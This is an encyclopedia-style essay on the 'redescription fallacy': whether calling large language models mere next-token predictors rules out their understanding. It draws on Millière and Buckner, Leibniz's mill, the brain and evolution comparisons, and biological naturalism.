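# The redescription fallacy: whether a simple description of a mechanism rules out understanding

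## What the redescription fallacy is

The redescription fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a system lacks some capacity merely because we can accurately describe how it works in simple, non-mental terms. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner coined the name in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) for a common argument about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and many people infer from this that the models cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner compared this inference to denying that a piano can produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings.

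Hardly anyone disputes the description itself, but people still disagree about what follows from it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), an experimental study of text from language models, has a subsection on the objection that such a model is only a next-token predictor. Critics of the piano comparison say it leaves out the real question, which is whether so simple a mechanism could ever produce the behaviour of an agent that understands.

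### The inference and its missing premise

Call the system S, the simple description D and the capacity C. The argument then runs:

1. D is a true description of S.
2. Therefore S lacks C.

As it stands this is invalid. C does not occur in the first line, and no rule of logic leads from a description that leaves C out to the absence of C. To repair the argument one has to add a premise:

1. D is a true description of S.
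2. No system that fits D can have C.
3. Therefore S lacks C.

Anyone who grants both premises must now grant the conclusion. But the added premise is a claim about every possible system that fits D, including systems nobody has built, and anyone who asserts it must give reasons for it. Sometimes mathematicians can prove such a claim, or a philosopher can argue for it from an account of what C is. A single system that fits D and has C refutes the added premise.

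In their 2024 statement of the fallacy, Millière and Buckner say that critics commit it when they hold that a system cannot model a cognitive capacity simply because its operations can be explained in less abstract, more deflationary terms, such as statistical calculation, linear algebra or next-token prediction. They make the same demand of such an argument, writing that it is valid only if it comes with evidence that a system so defined is inherently incapable of implementing the capacity. Strictly, the argument needs only a premise to that effect to be valid, and we need the evidence to believe the premise. The difference matters a little, because many sceptics hold the premise but have never written it down.

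The more systems D describes, the more the premise has to rule out. "Does arithmetic on arrays of numbers" is true of every language model, weather simulation and chess program. Anyone who infers a lack of understanding from it is claiming that no computer program could ever understand anything. Some philosophers defend that claim at length, but it is hardly common sense about chatbots. "Predicts the next token" is narrower, but it still covers everything from a table of word-pair frequencies to the largest models now in use.

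A sceptic may argue more weakly that most things that fit D lack C, so S probably lacks it too. This is a reasonable starting assumption. Millière and Buckner themselves propose, as a null hypothesis, that a language model merely retrieves memorised answers, like Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up replies in a giant table. They compare this to the practice in animal psychology of trying the deflationary explanation first. But a starting assumption should be dropped if examining S turns up evidence against it, and someone who infers from D alone that S lacks C skips that examination.

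Showing that an argument commits this fallacy also does not prove that S has C. For example, a pocket calculator feels no pain, but "it's only circuits" is a poor argument for that conclusion.

### From next-token prediction to a chatbot

Suppose a language model receives the text "To be or not to". It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probabilities add up to 1. To use made-up but plausible figures, "be" might get 0.90, "have" 0.02 and "do" 0.01, with the remaining 0.07 spread over tens of thousands of other tokens. In symbols, P(be | To be or not to) = 0.90, where the bar means "given".

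Training improves these guesses. The training program takes a passage from the corpus, whose next token is known, and computes a penalty called the loss, which is −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to that token. For "be" at 0.90, the loss is about 0.11. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give each token a probability of about 1/50,000, for a loss of about 10.8. The program then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another) to lower the loss slightly, and repeats this over billions of examples. The loss is the learning objective, meaning the quantity that training is meant to improve.

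The system writes by picking a token from the distribution, usually a likely one, appending it to the text and running again on the longer text. If "be" has probability 0.90 after "To be or not to", and a comma has probability 0.50 after "To be or not to be", then the two-token continuation "be" plus comma has probability 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. Repeating this multiplication for each further token gives the probability of a text of any length.

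Tokens do not always match whole words or numbers. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-4's vocabulary splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 encodes "940" as one token but "941" as two, which partly explains why these models had trouble with long sums.

A network with only this training is called a base model. It continues text fluently but is not much use, because it has no particular tendency to do what people ask. Developers turn it into a chatbot by post-training. They first train it further on curated examples of prompts and good responses. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to score responses as those people would, and the developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The most advanced models go through another stage of training,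 in which they learn to write out a chain of thought before they answer.

### The 2026 restatement

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey article for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, describe the fallacy differently. The inference they now warn against has a middle step: developers pretrain language models to minimise next-token prediction error, so all the models do is predict tokens, so they cannot have sophisticated capabilities such as reasoning. In their view, people who argue this way ignore post-training, which optimises the model for functions beyond next-token prediction, and confuse the learning objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does.

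The 2024 version covers any deflationary description of any system, including brains, and the objection is to the argument's logic. The 2026 version covers only language models and offers an explanation of why the argument goes wrong for them. The two versions also concern different capacities. In 2024 the question was whether a language model could be a good *model* of some part of cognition, in the scientific sense, and the proposed test was whether its operations, suitably organised, can implement the same processes or algorithms as the mind. In 2026 the question is whether the system has the capability at all. The 2024 test is stricter, because a system could reason in a way foreign to human minds and still fail it.

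Ignoring post-training is the easier of the two mistakes for a sceptic to avoid, because the sceptic can discuss only base models. (Millière and Buckner remark in an endnote that the terms "pretraining" and "posttraining" are misleading, since both are phases of training.) Taking the objective for a full description is a mistake about both base models and chatbots, and it bears directly on the missing premise.

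The later article also concedes that some questions about language models can be answered before anyone trains one. The training data and the objective plausibly limit what a model can learn to represent, and complexity theory, which studies the resources that computations need, gives provable bounds on what the standard network design can compute. Someone who argues from such a proof has supplied the missing premise. Stoljar and Zhang also supply it, in an argument that Millière and Buckner mention in another endnote. They argue that a language model could at best infer facts about bananas from statistics about the word "bananas", that such inferences are evidentially unsound, and that thought has to be rational in a way that rules them out. Millière and Buckner suspect that this argument fails because models may acquire representations of things other than words. It may well fail, but it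 does not commit the redescription fallacy.

The concessions do not cover the rest of a model's abilities. Nobody can reliably predict before training which capabilities a model will develop, although researchers can often trace them to the training data afterwards, as with a model that produces plausible chess moves after reading thousands of game transcripts. Both articles conclude that researchers have to study the trained model's behaviour and inner workings.

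### Three things the phrase can describe

The argument is persuasive partly because people call a language model a "predictor" in more than one sense. The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description help separate these senses. Marr held that one can describe any information-processing system by the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses (its representations and procedures), and the physical parts that run it. A cash register, for example, adds numbers, but it may do so in decimal or binary, and with gears or transistors. One cannot work out the description at one level from the description at another.

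*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Kelly, 2026) applies the scheme to language models. Next-token prediction is an answer at the level of the problem, and matrix multiplication on parallel hardware is one at the level of the parts. Researchers know least about the algorithm in between. Kelly compares treating the objective as a full explanation to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but does not explain the shape of the drainage system.

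With the levels apart, "next-token predictor" can describe a training task, a form of output or an internal algorithm.

"Next-token prediction" fully describes how a base model was trained, but only partly describes how a chatbot was. According to Kelly, this training objective alone makes models tend to favour probable continuations over accurate ones and do worse on tasks that are rare in the training text. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) cites similar work on how such models struggle with atypical data, and warns that next-token prediction in effect treats frequency as truth. These are good reasons to expect particular errors, but they fall far short of showing that no model trained this way could understand.

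The phrase accurately describes the output of every language model, before and after post-training, because the network emits a distribution over next tokens in both cases. But it rules out almost no account of how that output is produced, since the multiplication in the Hamlet example works for any probability distribution over texts, whatever process lies behind it. A person typing an email also produces one character after another, and an observer with enough data could in principle write down the odds of each, but nobody infers from this that the typist has no idea where the sentence is going.

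The phrase "predicting the next token" doesn't explain how a model makes its predictions, just as "adding" doesn't explain how a cash register adds. Linguists test language models with unfinished sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet". A network that went by the nearest noun would favour "is", while one that kept track of the grammatical subject would favour "are", yet both would be predicting the next token. According to Millière and Buckner, many experiments suggest that modern models are sensitive to this kind of sentence structure, and one could not have learned that from the name of the training task.

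People who commit the fallacy usually start with a correct description of a system's training task or the form of its output, then conclude that the system doesn't understand, which only facts about its algorithm could support.

### Two related diagnoses

Other philosophers, Cappelen and Dever (2025), locate the error in the word "just". In *Going Whole Hog*, a book defending the view that chatbots have minds, they describe the "Just an X" sceptic. Their examples come mostly from journalists and bloggers, along with some scholars, and include Gary Marcus's remark that language models are "little more than autocomplete on steroids". The sceptic argues that the system is an X and then concludes, with no further argument, that it is just an X. But Michael Jordan's being a basketball player does not mean he is just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen fibre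 and is also worth a hundred dollars.

Cappelen and Dever regard the move as more rhetorical than logical, which seems right. Describing a banknote with the word "just" doesn't make anyone doubt its value, because everyone is already sure of it. People are unsure whether a chatbot understands, so the same word can persuade them that it doesn't.

They then consider a more careful sceptic, who adds that the X features fully explain everything the system does. They reply that nobody has come close to showing this, for language models or for brains. They also argue that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has granted that the system does these things, and otherwise has assumed the conclusion.

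The second reply is too quick. A sceptic can describe what needs explaining in neutral terms, as which words come out after which prompts, and argue that if statistical prediction accounts for all of that, there is nothing left for understanding to explain. This argument is more than a play on the word "just", but it relies on the contestable premise that the two explanations compete. A full account of someone's speech in terms of neurons would not normally lead us to stop attributing beliefs to her. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine a family of arguments of roughly this type, which try to undercut talk of minds by offering another causal explanation of the behaviour. They find that such arguments challenge the claim that language models have full human-like minds, but do not conclusively rule out every attribution of a mental state.

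On the confusion between an objective and a full description, Millière and Buckner refer readers to *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024), which draws an analogy with natural selection and gives two arguments.

One is about function, which they take to be what designers have optimised a thing for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but when children started playing with it, the makers sold it as a toy and reworked it as one, with colours and moulds, so now it is a toy. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though people use it as a lubricant, because its makers developed it to displace water and have hardly changed the base product since. The authors think language models are like Play-Doh, because post-training optimises them to answer questions and give advice. They also challenge anyone who stops at "next-token predictor" to explain why they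 don't go further down and say that the system only crunches numbers. The natural answer is that training optimised it to predict tokens, but by that standard later training on other objectives counts as well.

This counts against the claim about what chatbots are for, but less against claims about what they can do. A firm may optimise an umbrella for gales and still produce one that fails in them. Similarly, a model that its developers have optimised for giving sensible answers might lack understanding altogether. Grzankowski and colleagues implicitly acknowledge this by setting aside the question of whether the models are sensitive to meaning. The argument also leaves base models in the same category as WD-40.

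Their other argument is that describing a model only as a token predictor leaves out explanations. Suppose one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. The first can correctly answer who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but does badly on questions about whisking an egg. Since both predict tokens, token prediction cannot explain the difference. The paper compares people who say "just next token" with biologists who tried to explain evolution from the standpoint of the gene alone and so, according to the paper, overlooked how genomes and organisms are organised. Language models have likewise learned networks of association among tokens, and any explanation of how whole paragraphs cohere has to include those networks.

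A sceptic can explain the baseball example by differences in the training texts, without referring to anything mental. The example therefore counts against the bare label "token prediction" but doesn't rule out richer deflationary accounts. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* makes a more modest argument against the label, which is easier to defend. The paper makes claims about patterns in what models write and disclaims any conclusion about genuine cognition. Someone who knows only that token prediction produced the text can't say in advance why a pattern has the shape it has, why it varies with how researchers elicit it, or why three models with different training diverge.

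### Four things "understanding" may mean

So far C has been a placeholder. When people deny that a language model understands, they may mean that it does not behave competently, that its internal processing is the wrong kind, that its words mean nothing or are about nothing, or that it has no conscious experience. How well the inference works depends on which of these they mean.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, sort accounts of understanding along similar lines, into those based on ability and those based on an internal model, with possible extra requirements about a system's history and about experience. They illustrate the difference with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP consults a table of past measurements and scores 83% on a test. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², which leaves out air resistance, and scores 76%.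 Someone who equates understanding with performance will say LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, at least on that test. Someone who treats performance as evidence about a program's internal workings will pick EQUATION, which also handles times that are not in the table.

If understanding means only competent behaviour, tests can settle whether a system has it, and describing the mechanism doesn't undo a result the system has already achieved. A proof that no system of that kind could perform the task would be relevant, but observed success would then show that the proof didn't cover this system or that the test was easier than the task. Tests can also make a system look less able than it is. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the difficulty language models had in counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the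 letters, so they compare the failure to a limit of perception. In this case, a low-level description explains the error and so weakens the case that the model lacks an ability.

The sceptic is right to look at internal processing, because how the system works is what matters, but the description they choose is too general. "Takes a time and returns a distance" is true of both LOOK-UP and EQUATION, which differ in how they get the distance. Showing that a language model only looks things up would be relevant, but "predicts the next token" doesn't show this, because a model could predict tokens by looking things up or by working them out. Even close inspection may give a mixed answer. Millière and Buckner note that what researchers find inside networks usually matches a tidy algorithm only roughly, and can turn out to be a collection of separate rules of thumb.

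Facts about training matter most plausibly to questions of meaning, since on several theories what a word means depends on how its user learned it or on what the user intends. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from the premises that literal meaning requires intentions of a certain kind and that language models cannot plausibly have them. Answering this sceptical argument requires disputing its premises, which it states explicitly. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, start from a different theory, on which a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. Those roles are relations between internal states, so nobody could tell from the architecture alone whether a model has them. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, counts five standard positions,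 which differ partly over whether the meaning in question depends on inference or on reference to the world, and partly over whether it belongs to bare language models or to chatbots trained on feedback.

Millière and Buckner think next-token prediction seems, at first glance, like the wrong objective for giving a network's internal states the function of tracking the world. They also report Mollo and Millière's argument that post-training on human preferences can give states this function, because it selects them partly for their contribution to factually accurate answers. If this is correct, a base model and the chatbot built from it could differ in whether their internal states are about anything outside language, even though their output has the same form.

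Whether language models are conscious is a separate question. Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious, either because consciousness may depend on living, metabolic processes or because the usual network design lacks feedback loops and a "global workspace" that pools information from different parts of a system. Neither reason concerns token prediction. Engineers could train a network with both features to predict tokens, and the same simple description would apply to it, but someone who finds those features important would have to judge it differently from today's models. Grzankowski and colleagues also treat consciousness separately. They accept everyday practice as defeasible grounds for ascribing knowledge, beliefs and desires to chatbots, provided those states are understood in undemanding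 terms, but they ask for much more caution about ascribing experience.

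## The piano and the brain

Millière and Buckner follow their piano example with one they consider more pointed. We can truly describe a brain's activity as a collection of neural firings, but nobody concludes from this that brains do not think. The piano example is enough to show that the inference is invalid, but the brain example involves minds, so a sceptic about machines has to explain why the same argument fails for brains.

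### How hammers and strings make a chord

When a pianist presses a key, a set of levers throws a felt-covered hammer at the strings for that note and lifts a damper off them. The hammer bounces away, and the strings keep vibrating until the pianist releases the key and the damper drops back. The frequency f of a string depends on its length L, its tension T and its mass per unit of length μ:

f = (1/2L) × √(T/μ)

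On a piano in standard tuning, middle C vibrates about 261.6 times a second, the E above it 329.6 times and the G above that 392.0 times. Anyone who presses the three keys together hears a C major chord. The frequencies are very nearly in the ratio 4:5:6. Each string also vibrates, more faintly, at roughly whole-number multiples of its main frequency, and the ratio makes some of these overtones almost coincide, so the notes blend. For example, three times the C is about 784.9 and twice the G is about 784.0. If the pianist plays C together with C sharp, at 277.2, the two notes are so close that they interfere. The sound swells and fades between 15 and 16 times a second, which most listeners hear as roughness.

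Timing matters too. If the pianist plays C, releases the key and waits ten seconds before playing E, the two notes never sound together, because the damper has already silenced the C. Over longer stretches, a C major chord can sound like an ending after a G major chord, or like a beginning if nothing comes before it.

A single strike has a pitch and a loudness, but harmony, as musicians usually use the word, is a relation between notes. "Hammers striking strings" is equally true of a sonata, a cat walking along the keyboard and a child hitting one key over and over. It leaves out which strings the hammers hit and when, and harmony depends on both.

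An argument form is invalid if even one case has a true premise and a false conclusion. The piano is such a case, because it is hammers striking strings, yet it can produce harmony.

### What a sceptic can say against the piano

A sceptic can grant all of this and still think the piano example misses the point. Everyone knows that pianos make harmony because everyone has heard one, whereas people disagree about whether language models understand. Cappelen and Dever admit that examples like their banknote are easy cases, and the sceptic can say the same of the piano. If the example makes us feel that a chatbot probably has some further feature too, that confidence comes from a case we had already checked.

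A piano also doesn't organise anything. A composer chose the notes and a pianist strikes them, and if we admire the harmony we credit one or both of them. Many sceptics believe something similar about language models. People who understood what they were writing produced the training text, and on this view whatever sense there is in the output comes from them. *What Do Language Models Model?*, by the philosopher Colin Klein (2025), describes a family of such views, on which a model captures a collection of text without having the capacities that produced it. The listener matters too, since a person hears the chord and the piano does not. Grzankowski and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and others, who argue that when a model's text seems to make sense, the impression comes from our own understanding of language.

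Physics also explains how strikes add up to a chord. The pressure wave at the listener's ear is very nearly the sum of the waves from the separate strings, and anyone who knows their frequencies and loudness can calculate it. Nobody can yet explain in a similar way how predicting tokens could add up to understanding, and the sceptic can say that this is the real difference between the piano and the token predictor.

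A serious sceptic therefore supplies the missing premise, or something close to it, by holding that mechanisms this simple cannot produce the behaviour of agents that understand. Popular writers sometimes state this premise outright. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", and the word "cannot" would make the inference valid. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* objects that Harper's account of how language models work is wrong, which leaves his premise with little support.

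Defenders of the piano example can answer that it was meant only to test whether the argument is valid. Such a test needs a case where the conclusion is plainly false, so an uncontroversial example was the right choice. Millière and Buckner do not offer the piano as evidence that language models understand anything. They ask critics for evidence of incapacity, and they object to sweeping claims that no experiment could disconfirm. They also write of operations "when appropriately organized", so they did not overlook organisation.

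The objection about composers needs a different reply. A player piano plays from a paper roll with nobody at the keys, but its chords are still chords, because harmony does not depend on who arranged the notes. Understanding may be different if, as some theories hold, a word's meaning depends on its user's history, but a sceptic who relies on such a theory is no longer arguing from the simple description alone. The comparison with a paper roll is also imperfect, because a roll plays one piece, while a language model must respond to prompts that its training text never contained.

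The sceptic's phrase "mechanisms this simple" is also somewhat suspect, because it fits the description better than the model. Millière and Buckner put the size of large language models at between ten billion and a trillion adjustable numbers, and "predicts the next token" leaves out how training has set any of them. A sceptic who means that the basic operations are simple is right, but the hammers in a piano are simple in the same way.

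Whatever is true of language models, a simple description of a mechanism is not enough by itself to rule out understanding. But the piano example doesn't affect the sceptic's premise about token predictors, and it doesn't show that machine understanding is likely.

### Leibniz's mill

The brain is a better test than the piano because the capacity in question is understanding itself. No single neuron understands English. A neuron receives signals from other neurons, and if they push its voltage past a threshold, it fires a brief electrical pulse, which releases chemicals that affect other neurons.

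Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that no arrangement of such parts could explain perception. In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), he imagines a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another, but nothing that could explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances, which have no parts, and never to a composite or a machine.

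Leibniz accepted that his argument applies to brains, so pointing this out does not refute him. He held that a brain considered as a mechanism does not perceive either. Besides the description of the mechanism, he relies on the premise that if the parts of a machine did produce perception, someone who inspected them would be able to see how.

Leibniz designed a calculating machine that could multiply, which is a good test of that premise. A visitor inside an enlarged version would see toothed drums turning wheels, but no numbers. To find the multiplication, the visitor would have to know which digit each wheel position stands for and follow the wheels through many turns. So a machine can have a capacity that nobody would notice by watching its parts push one another.

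This reply works better for some capacities than for others. Once the visitor knows how the wheels encode digits, nothing about the multiplication is left to explain. Many philosophers think conscious experience is different, because even a complete map of the brain's activity would seem not to explain why having that brain feels like anything. Leibniz was writing about perception, and his mill is still a problem for mechanical accounts of experience. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that a machine can reason or follow the meaning of a sentence, if those are abilities.

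### Two quick objections from Klein

Klein calls the redescription move "too cheap" and gives two brief reasons. One is that it undermines itself. If someone says that a language model only does linear algebra, one can reply in the same way that the computer contains only logic gates. If a lower-level description ruled out everything it omitted, there would be no linear algebra either. The critic evidently believes that suitably arranged logic gates do multiply matrices, and so already accepts that a system can have features its lowest-level description omits.

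A sceptic can reply that matrix multiplication follows from what the gates do, given a way of reading their states as numbers, and that nobody has shown the same for understanding. That is a fair reply, but it gives up the original argument, because it relies on a gap in our explanations rather than on the word "only".

Klein's other reason is that the argument applies equally to us, because all we are doing is "sloshing chemicals around". This is a counterexample, because if the inference were good, it would show that people do not think, and they do. It therefore avoids the weakness of many "you too" replies, which is that a critic can be guilty of a fault and still be right about it in others.

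Klein wants a better argument than one that rules out understanding because the mechanism has a simple description. He remarks that the more deflationary a conclusion is, the stronger the argument it arguably needs. Later in the same paper, he uses mathematical properties of the transformer design to argue that language models do not process language in the format that people use.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that sceptics who think a low-level explanation leaves nothing for mental states to explain must either accept that the same reasoning debunks human minds, or explain why low-level and mental explanations compete in a language model but not in a person.

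Some philosophers accept the consequence for people. They argue that if the firing of neurons is sufficient to make someone's arm move, her wish to reach for a glass doesn't cause the movement, unless the movement has two sufficient causes at once. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge this argument in a note and quote Jerry Fodor's remark that if his wanting isn't causally responsible for his reaching, "it's the end of the world". Most sceptics about chatbots do not want to go that far, so they have to find a difference between people and chatbots.

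### Evolution, prediction and minds

People also compare the training of a language model with natural selection. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, suggest that by the sceptic's logic human beings are "just next-child producers", since natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. They call the comparison facetious, and use it to expose the assumption that a simple objective must produce a simple system.

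Scott Alexander develops the comparison in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Evolution optimised humans for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a maths problem is thinking about carrying the one, not about sex or how a good grade might lead to a job and then to children. A monk who vows celibacy makes that decision with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction.

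Alexander then admits that this version is slightly off because it mixes two levels. Evolution gave us ways of learning rather than writing our knowledge into the genome, which is too small to hold it. According to a theory called predictive coding, the most powerful of these ways of learning constantly predicts what the senses will deliver next and adjusts the brain when the prediction is wrong. Predicting the next token corresponds to that process, and the company that designs the model corresponds to evolution.

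| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the learner | Evolution, through survival and reproduction | Companies, in pursuit of profit |
| How the learner learns | Predicting the next sensory input | Predicting the next token |
| What learning builds, on Alexander's account | A model of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | A model of the world, and methods for handling problems |
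| What carries it out | Neurons and synapses | Weights and the arithmetic on them |

Anyone who predicts well what a tiger will do next must have learned something about tigers, such as that they pounce. Alexander argues that prediction is how both brains and language models came to be organised as they are, but that it doesn't describe what the resulting thoughts are like in either case. He says a person is also a predictor on the levels where a model is a next-token predictor.

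Alexander's claim about the brain is less secure than he makes it sound. Predictive coding is an influential theory of how brains work, but it may be wrong or explain only some of what they do. He calls it a close but not exact analogue of token prediction. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten adds that prediction leaves out a speaker's motives, since people also generate and evaluate what they say. The evolutionary comparison avoids these worries because we can know that natural selection produced the brain without having a theory of how the brain works.

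### How much the brain comparison proves

Natural selection also produced moss, bacteria and tapeworms. Most of what this simple objective has shaped understands nothing, so the human case shows that a simple objective can lead to understanding but gives no reason to expect that it usually will. Brains disprove the general claims that nothing with simple parts can understand and that nothing shaped by a simple objective can. They leave open whether something trained only to predict text can understand, because no brain was trained that way.

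Hussain and colleagues concede several differences that a sceptic might cite. Our ancestors lived in an environment possibly richer than any collection of online text, and they had complex nervous systems and competed for resources, which may have favoured the kinds of intermediate goals that lead to cognition. Hussain and colleagues answer that a model might acquire such goals from its training text, because people with all sorts of purposes wrote most of it, and a network that captured those purposes could predict the text better. This is a reason to look for such goals in a trained model, though it doesn't show that any particular model has acquired them.

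We also have reasons unrelated to neurons for thinking that other people understand. Each of us starts from our own case, and other people resemble us in body, behaviour and upbringing. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that we have less evidence of this kind for a chatbot, but doubt that having a circulatory system matters in principle. They quote Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal. Harnad says we would not need to see the pen-pal to infer that they had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that wrote just as well merely because it was a machine.

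Harnad is right that being a machine should not settle whether something understands. But letters from a stranger are strong evidence of understanding partly because we know how people come to write letters. A system trained on millions of letters might produce similar ones in a different way, so learning about the training reasonably weakens that evidence.

How much weaker the evidence is depends on what it is evidence of. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that when a model describes feelings, its training on human descriptions of feelings is plausibly a complete explanation of the output, and one that competes with the explanation that it has feelings. They do not think the same holds for reasoning. Filling the blank in "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is ___" is both a token prediction and a small exercise in logic. Broad training data includes many such exercises,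 and a network might get better at them by learning to reason, though this isn't guaranteed.

A little probability theory makes the difference between people and chatbots clearer. Bayes' rule says how much a piece of information D should change the odds that a system has a capacity C:

new odds = old odds × P(D | C) / P(D | not C)

Neurons fire in dreamless sleep, in the spinal cord and in jellyfish. They are about equally likely to be firing in a person's head whether or not she understands Portuguese, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and learning that they are firing hardly changes the odds that she does. Similarly, if we already know that a system is a language model, being told that it predicts tokens should not change the odds that it understands, because every language model predicts tokens. The prior odds are overwhelming for a fluent adult, but for a language model they depend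 on the rest of the evidence.

Someone who thought she was chatting with a person and then learned that it was a language model should be less confident that it understands, because she has lost all the evidence that depended on its being human. This may partly explain why the simple description feels so persuasive, since people often hear it at the same time as they learn that the speaker isn't human.

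### The biological naturalist's answer

Biological naturalists do distinguish brains from machines, because they hold that consciousness requires properties of living things. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version of this view in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, and would reject "neurons firing" as an adequate account of a brain.

In a computer, engineers keep software and hardware separate so that the same program can run on different machines. Seth argues that brains have no such division. Each neuron maintains itself, and he cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism. A silicon part that did everything such a neuron does would need a metabolism too. A well-known thought experiment about machine consciousness depends on imagining that neurons could be swapped for silicon one at a time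 without changing how they function. Seth concludes that this is impossible.

Like Alexander, Seth holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs, but he draws a very different conclusion because he considers what the predictions are for. A brain's main job is to keep its body alive, and predicting heart rate or blood oxygen helps it control them. In his view, emotions and moods are closely connected to this regulation, which extends to the chemistry of individual cells. He argues that a computer could simulate the regulation and the emotions without having either, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet.

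Seth says that he has no conclusive argument and that his view is a minority one. More importantly, he is writing about consciousness rather than understanding. He accepts that AI systems can reasonably be said to have some form of intelligence, because intelligence is a matter of what a system can do. He also reports the classic result that networks of very simple artificial neurons, with a tape-like memory, can in principle run any algorithm. So if understanding consists in running the right algorithm, simple parts don't rule it out. Seth's case supports a sceptic who thinks that understanding requires experience, but gives little support to one who thinks that chatbots cannot reason.

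Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, ask what would count as evidence for such views. They apply the redescription fallacy to consciousness, saying that describing an AI as "just trained to predict the next word" no more rules out consciousness than describing people as "just selected to pass on their genes" does. But they do not accuse biological naturalists in general of the fallacy. They divide the possible views into two groups by whether they hold that living tissue processes information in ways that nothing else could.

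A biological naturalist could hold that biology matters to consciousness even when it makes no difference to how the brain processes information. Klatzmann and Doerig imagine a patient in whom surgeons replace a part of the brain crucial for consciousness with a chip that processes information identically. The patient behaves as before and insists on being conscious. On the naturalist's view, the patient may no longer be conscious, but no experiment could reveal this, because experiments on consciousness ultimately depend on what people report. Researchers have already implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who reported simple visual experiences. The naturalist would have to keep doubting such reports, however reliable they were.

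The other kind of biological naturalist says that living tissue does process information in a special way. This claim is testable, but Klatzmann and Doerig want its defenders to show both that the special feature is unique to biology and that consciousness depends on it. Their example is continuous change. Brains vary smoothly while digital computers work in discrete steps, and in a chaotic system tiny rounding errors soon grow large. The weather is chaotic too, yet digital models capture how hurricanes form and move. So a biological naturalist who appeals to continuity has to explain why it matters for consciousness when it doesn't matter for modelling hurricanes, and predict when consciousness should appear and disappear as continuity does.

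Their demand is reasonable as a rule for research, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the untestable view is false. The patient with the chip is a problem for both their opponents and functionalists, since anyone who says the patient is *still* conscious is also trusting the reports, and no further experiment could show that this trust is justified. Seth's essay seems to make both testable and untestable claims. His argument about neurons and metabolism implies that silicon could not do the same work, whereas his suggestion that life matters "rather than information processing" sounds more like the untestable kind.

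### Three ways to supply the missing premise

A sceptic who accepts that a simple description of a mechanism doesn't by itself rule out understanding still has several good ways to argue. She could look for a proof that the system is incapable of understanding, name something that understanding needs and the system lacks, or point to the system's record of failures.

To prove that a language model's mechanism rules out understanding, a sceptic must define a class of systems and a task exactly, and show that no system in the class can perform the task. The sceptic must then show that the model belongs to the class and that anything with understanding could perform the task. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) is an early attempt to make precise the common suspicion that systems which predict one token at a time are badly suited to planning. It gives a counterexample in which a next-token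 predictor can fail at a task even after training on many samples of it. A proof would have to show that every such system must fail, which the counterexample does not do.

A sceptic who argues from a missing ingredient also has to show both that understanding needs the ingredient and that the system lacks it. Seth proposes life as the ingredient consciousness needs. John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. Bender and colleagues point to a history of communicating with other speakers, which a model trained on text has never had. Hussain and colleagues exempt such arguments from their criticism, because a sceptic who distinguishes the form of language from its meaning has at least said what is supposedly missing. It is usually easier to show that an ingredient is absent than that it is needed. Some ingredients may also not stay absent for long. Klatzmann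 and Doerig note that current systems largely lack bodies, but see no barrier in principle to giving them bodies in the next decade or so.

A record of failure is different because it is evidence about a particular system and need not rest on any claim about all token predictors. Grzankowski and colleagues use the analogy of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would start to suspect that the student had memorised her questions. Similarly, if a model succeeds on familiar problems but fails when someone changes a detail, we should be less confident that it has the general ability.

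One of their examples is an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, his son is rushed to hospital, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, users found that language models still gave this answer in versions where the mother had died in the crash or where the text stressed that the surgeon was a man. This was probably recall of a familiar answer.

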